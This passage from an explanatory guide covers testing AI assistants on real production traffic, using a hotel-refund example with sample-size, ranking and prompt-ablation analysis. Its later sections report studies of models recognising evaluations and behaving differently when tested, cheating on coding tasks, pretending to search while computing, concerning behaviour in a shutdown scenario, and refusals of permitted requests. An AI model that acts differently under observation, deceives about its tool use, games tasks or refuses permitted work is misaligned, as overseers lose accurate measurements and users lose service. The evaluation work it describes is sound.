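| Issue a refund | 5% | 25% |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½ × (35 + 0 + 15 + 20) = 35 percentage points, so 35% of the benchmark's calls would have to go to different tools to match the traffic.

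Wang and colleagues found that no single measure was enough. When they blanked out words in the original requests and had a model fill the gaps, the new set became more diverse but less faithful. Agents' rankings stayed largely the same because the more capable models still scored higher, so this stability is of little use to an operator choosing between models of similar ability. The experiments also used existing benchmarks as the "real" data and ranked only three small models, so they don't show how well the measures work on production logs.

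### Sampling the traffic

The hotel should draw requests at random from recent weeks, not from its file of complaints. Williams and colleagues compared random replays with an OpenAI test made of real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. In 13 cases, a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the OpenAI test did so in seven. Prompts chosen for their difficulty can therefore be a poor guide, even when they are real.

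Before testing, the hotel must remove details that identify guests. It should replace them consistently instead of deleting them, because some determine the correct answer. If software changes a check-in date but not the cancellation date, a late cancellation may become an early one. Someone should confirm that each edited request still has the same correct answer.

To estimate an error rate p within a margin d at 95% confidence, the hotel needs about

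n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

requests. For an expected rate of 10% and a margin of three points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384. A margin of one point would require about 3,460. Running one request five times doesn't turn it into five requests. It shows how much the model's replies vary, but gives no information about what other guests will ask.

The hotel's sample of 400 requests is enough to estimate each rate, but not to show that two rates agree within three points. With two separate samples of 400 requests and error rates near 10%, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.2 points. Even if the two observed rates were identical, the hotel would need about 770 requests in each sample to rule out a gap of more than three points.

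An operator that hasn't launched could use emails and chats that its staff have answered, though people may write differently to an assistant. Public conversations are another substitute. Sheahan and Carroll replayed old public chats and estimated the rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT to within roughly a factor of three on average. Their errors were about 37 times as large for kinds of misbehaviour tied to tools and longer tasks as for other kinds. A hotel assistant that changes bookings is closer to the tool-based cases. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a similar approach for coding agents, in which a model continues public coding sessions over several turns.

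### Running each request under three prompts

The hotel next prepares three versions of each case, changing the prompt but keeping the guest's message and the correct outcome the same. Suppose a guest whose airline has cancelled her flight asks for a refund 30 hours before check-in.

- The benchmark-style prompt is short and gives the rule directly: "If the airline cancelled the guest's flight, refund the booking."
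- The company-wording prompt is equally short but uses the hotel's language: "Carrier-side disruption: release funds in full."
- The production prompt bans refunds on late cancellations in one section and makes an exception for carrier-side disruption several pages later.

The model also needs a copy of the booking system as it was when the guest wrote, because a poor copy can ruin the forecast. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but in live use it did so in 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test set-up and the live one.

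They later tried to make tool use more realistic in replays of coding sessions, where a second model wrote the tools' replies. They gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a store of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. Another model then had to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Without the extra material, it did so 11.6% of the time.

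Three models, three prompts and 400 requests produce 3,600 replies, too many for most operators to read. An automatic judge can score all of them. People can then label a random sample from each combination of model and prompt, without knowing which model wrote each reply. Every combination needs a sample because the judge may miss more errors under one prompt than another. The hotel can use these labels to correct the judge's rates, as for COPAL. Suppose the corrected results are as follows.

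| Test | Model J | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own items | 8% | 11% | 15% |
| Hotel's requests, benchmark-style prompt | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| Hotel's requests, company wording | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Hotel's requests, production prompt | 13% | 9% | 17% |

All three rates fall in the second row, which shows the effect of the traffic mix, because the hotel's requests are easier than the benchmark's items. The hotel's wording and full prompt then raise the rates again. For Model L, the two effects nearly cancel out, so the benchmark comes within two points of the production result partly by luck. For Model J, the benchmark is five points too low.

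### Comparing rankings and kinds of error

The benchmark puts Model J first, but Model K does best under the production prompt. Chance could explain this switch, so the hotel should put a confidence interval around each difference. Because all three models answered the same 400 requests, the hotel can compare them request by request. Model J failed on 34 requests that Model K handled correctly, and the reverse happened on 18. This gives Model K a lead of four points, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 7.5. Ignoring the pairing would have widened the interval to −0.3 to 8.3, and the hotel couldn't have ruled out a tie.

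Zhi and colleagues call a pair of models preserved if the same model does clearly better on both tests, reversed if a different model does clearly better on each, and unresolved if either interval includes zero. The table shows these labels for the hotel's models.

| Pair | Lead on the benchmark | Lead under the production prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| J and K | J by 3 points (0.4 to 5.6) | K by 4 points (0.5 to 7.5) | Reversed |
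| K and L | K by 4 points (1.1 to 6.9) | K by 8 points (3.9 to 12.1) | Preserved |
| J and L | J by 7 points (4.2 to 9.8) | J by 4 points (−0.3 to 8.3) | Unresolved |

In the drone study, the answer depended on the task. For debris on roads, all four models scored lower on 200 generated images than on 76 real ones, but they ranked in the same order. Of the six pairs of models, three kept their order and three were unresolved. To check whether the larger size of the generated set affected the result, the team repeatedly drew 76 images from it. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model on the real images, came first in all 10,000 draws, but the complete order matched in 71% of them.

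For traffic objects such as cars and pedestrians, the model that came first on real images came last on generated ones. The team calculated no intervals for that test, so its reversals are less certain. The two tests also used different models and image generators, and can't show why only one ranking held.

The hotel can use the drone team's protocol because it only requires scoring the same models on two sets of cases. The hotel's version is stronger in one respect, since it can give every model the same request under different prompts, whereas the drone team's real and generated images weren't matched. The drone results don't show how often policy benchmarks rank models correctly, because finding an object in a photograph is a different task from applying a refund rule and usually has a less debatable answer.

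SynAE summarises this kind of comparison in two numbers. Its task difficulty difference is the average absolute gap in success rates, here (5 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 3 points. Its ranking measure is Spearman's correlation, here 0.5. The hotel could not tell from either number that the model with the highest benchmark score was the wrong choice.

Correlations are also very imprecise when there are few models. A common way to approximate the 95% interval for a correlation r is to convert it to ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and convert the results back. For a correlation of 0.8, the interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.96 with nine models, and still from 0.62 to 0.90 with 30. The formula doesn't work for the hotel's three models, because n − 3 is zero. Two rankings of three models would also match by chance one time in six, so the hotel should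 rely on the pairs.

The hotel should compare each kind of error separately. Most of Model J's errors on the benchmark are refusals of permitted requests, but 25 of its 52 errors under the production prompt are unauthorised refunds. The kinds of error a model makes can change even when its rank doesn't. In the road-debris test, one model kept its rank, but its false alarms rose from 1.9 to 10.2 per image on the generated set.

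### Tracing the gap to a feature

Model J makes errors on 5% of the hotel's requests under the benchmark-style prompt and 13% under the production prompt. To find what causes the difference, the hotel can add each feature of the production prompt on its own to the benchmark-style prompt, then remove each on its own from the production prompt. Each change must keep the correct outcome the same. Deleting the exception for cancelled flights would make it correct to refuse the guest's refund, so the hotel should replace the exception with a direct rule that leads to the same decision.

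| Feature | Replacement when removed | Errors when added (5% before) | Errors when removed (13% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | A direct rule for each situation | 6% | 8.5% |
| Delegated approvals | A stated limit for each employee | 6% | 12% |
| Company wording | Everyday terms | 7% | 11% |
| Legal duty | A lawful written rule on deletion requests | 5% | 13% |
| Length | Only the rules that the request needs | 5.5% | 9% |

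The increases from adding the features one at a time total only 4.5 points, and the decreases from removing them total 11.5, so neither column accounts for the eight-point gap. Exceptions and length interact here, and one feature may cause trouble only when another is present, so the hotel needs to test features in pairs.

| | Short prompt | Full length |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rules | 5% | 5.5% |
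| Exceptions | 6% | 10% |

If the two effects added up, the last cell would be 6.5%. The other 3.5 points appear only when the model has to find an exception in a long prompt. Adding either feature alone doesn't produce these points, and removing either one eliminates them, so summing the effects of the two removals counts them twice. The whole gap consists of 4.5 points from the single features and 3.5 from the combination. The hotel could move each exception next to its rule without shortening the prompt.

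Five features give 32 possible prompts and ten pairs of features. A standard fractional factorial design needs only 16 of those prompts to estimate the effect of each feature and the interaction within each pair, provided that combinations of three or more features add little. That still means 6,400 replies for one model, so it makes sense to study only the model that the hotel is likely to choose or the one with the largest gap.

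Small effects in such a table may also be noise. An increase from 5% to 6% is only four requests out of 400. The zero for the legal duty is even less informative, because a sample of this size might include one deletion request or none. The hotel should write perhaps 100 requests for each feature it cares about, including some where the feature almost applies. It can then use each feature's share of traffic to work out how much that feature adds to the overall rate.

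Developers have used the same logic to find the source of a gap. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its live behaviour, so any difference came mainly from the test set-up. They then compared those replays with replays of conversations from its predecessor's period, which isolated the effect of older traffic. The set-up caused the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The two effects sometimes had opposite signs and partly cancelled, as they do for the hotel's Model L.

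Researchers can separate the request from its surroundings in a similar way. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute took tasks from its staff's real coding sessions and ran them in a test environment. If a model treats such a task as a test, the environment is probably the reason.

### Whether models recognise the test

A model may follow rules more carefully when it identifies a conversation as a likely test than it would with real users, creating a gap that a list of prompt features will not reveal. Tests built from production conversations are much harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real traffic or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% for each of six groups of conventional tests. Its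 reasoning often referred to obvious signs such as exam-style questions. None of the six groups tested policy-following in customer service, where a routine booking request might look less like a test.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 explicitly identified the situation as an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming. It never did so in the tests of coding and question-answering ability, even though it could identify nearly all of them as tests when asked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar check and finds that a newer model mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety evaluations as in deployment. The exception was a test of attempts to get around its safeguards.

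Benchmark designers can use production material to make their tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave real system prompts, tool definitions and code to Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to test another. A judge model asked to pick the more realistic of a test and a real session then chose the test 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. The tested model cheated on its coding tasks about as often as before.

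The effects of a realistic setting and a realistic task can also interact. In a scenario about a model facing shutdown, using real prompts and tools alone left the figure near 0%. Rewriting the scenario alone raised it to 15.0%, and making both changes raised it to 19.3%. For the hotel, placing an obviously artificial request under the real production prompt may therefore not be enough.

Newer models are harder to convince that a test is real. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the tested model criticise each step of a scenario so that another model could make it more realistic. Even after these revisions, Claude Opus 4.8 picked the test as the more realistic transcript only 7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 only 6%. Concerning behaviour increased in three of the four models but decreased in GPT-5.5. Differences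 in how often the models recognised the test may not explain these changes, because the revised scenarios also contained subtler requests.

These percentages depend on how researchers ask the question. Menon's *Measuring eval awareness* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a synthetic transcript 30 to 43 percentage points more often when it came second in the pair. An operator using this check should show each pair in both orders. It should also compare error rates on real messages with those on invented messages that raise the same policy question, since a difference in behaviour matters more than whether the model can spot a test.

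### Rare cases, privacy and stale results

A random sample can easily miss the most serious errors. If one request in 1,000 leads to a serious breach, a sample of 400 has about a two in three chance of containing none. The hotel would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It can add rare cases on purpose, but it should report them separately and weight them by their share of traffic. For example, composed requests make up about 2% of its traffic. If the hotel added 100 of these and Model K failed on 30, pooling them with the original 400 would raise Model K's error rate from 9% to 13.2%, although nothing in production had changed.

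Testers can find such cases by searching the logs for signs of trouble. OpenAI, for example, uses models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsens and check whether the assistant's behaviour was the cause. Staff who have handled serious cases can write more test cases. A language model may be a poor substitute for these staff. hamel.dev's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025) warns that generated test data often misses the quirks of specialised documents such as legal filings and medical records.

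Privacy rules also remove some requests from the sample. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attachments. Their forecasts are therefore most reliable for the kinds of traffic they kept. If the hotel excludes messages with attachments, it may lose the medical certificates that guests send to support refund claims, and the exceptions that apply to those claims. It should record how many requests of each type it removed.

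Operators can also spoil the test by using it to improve the prompt. Suppose the hotel tries 20 versions of its prompt on the same 400 requests, and each has a true error rate of 10%. If the results varied independently, the best version would show an error rate of about 7.2% by luck. The effect would usually be smaller, because the same requests tend to be hard under every version. The hotel should still revise its prompt on one set of requests and use a second set only once, for the final measurement.

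Even a sound result will go out of date. Prompts change between releases, and Simpson and colleagues saw behaviour improve under unchanged model names. Misbehaviour rates can also drift without a new model. In the ChatGPT data, the typical variation within one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the system prompt. The hotel should run all its candidates in the same week and store the prompt and model versions with the results. After editing a rule, it can rerun the affected requests once someone has checked whether their correct outcomes have changed. It needs a new sample of traffic after a change of model or a major rewrite of the prompt.
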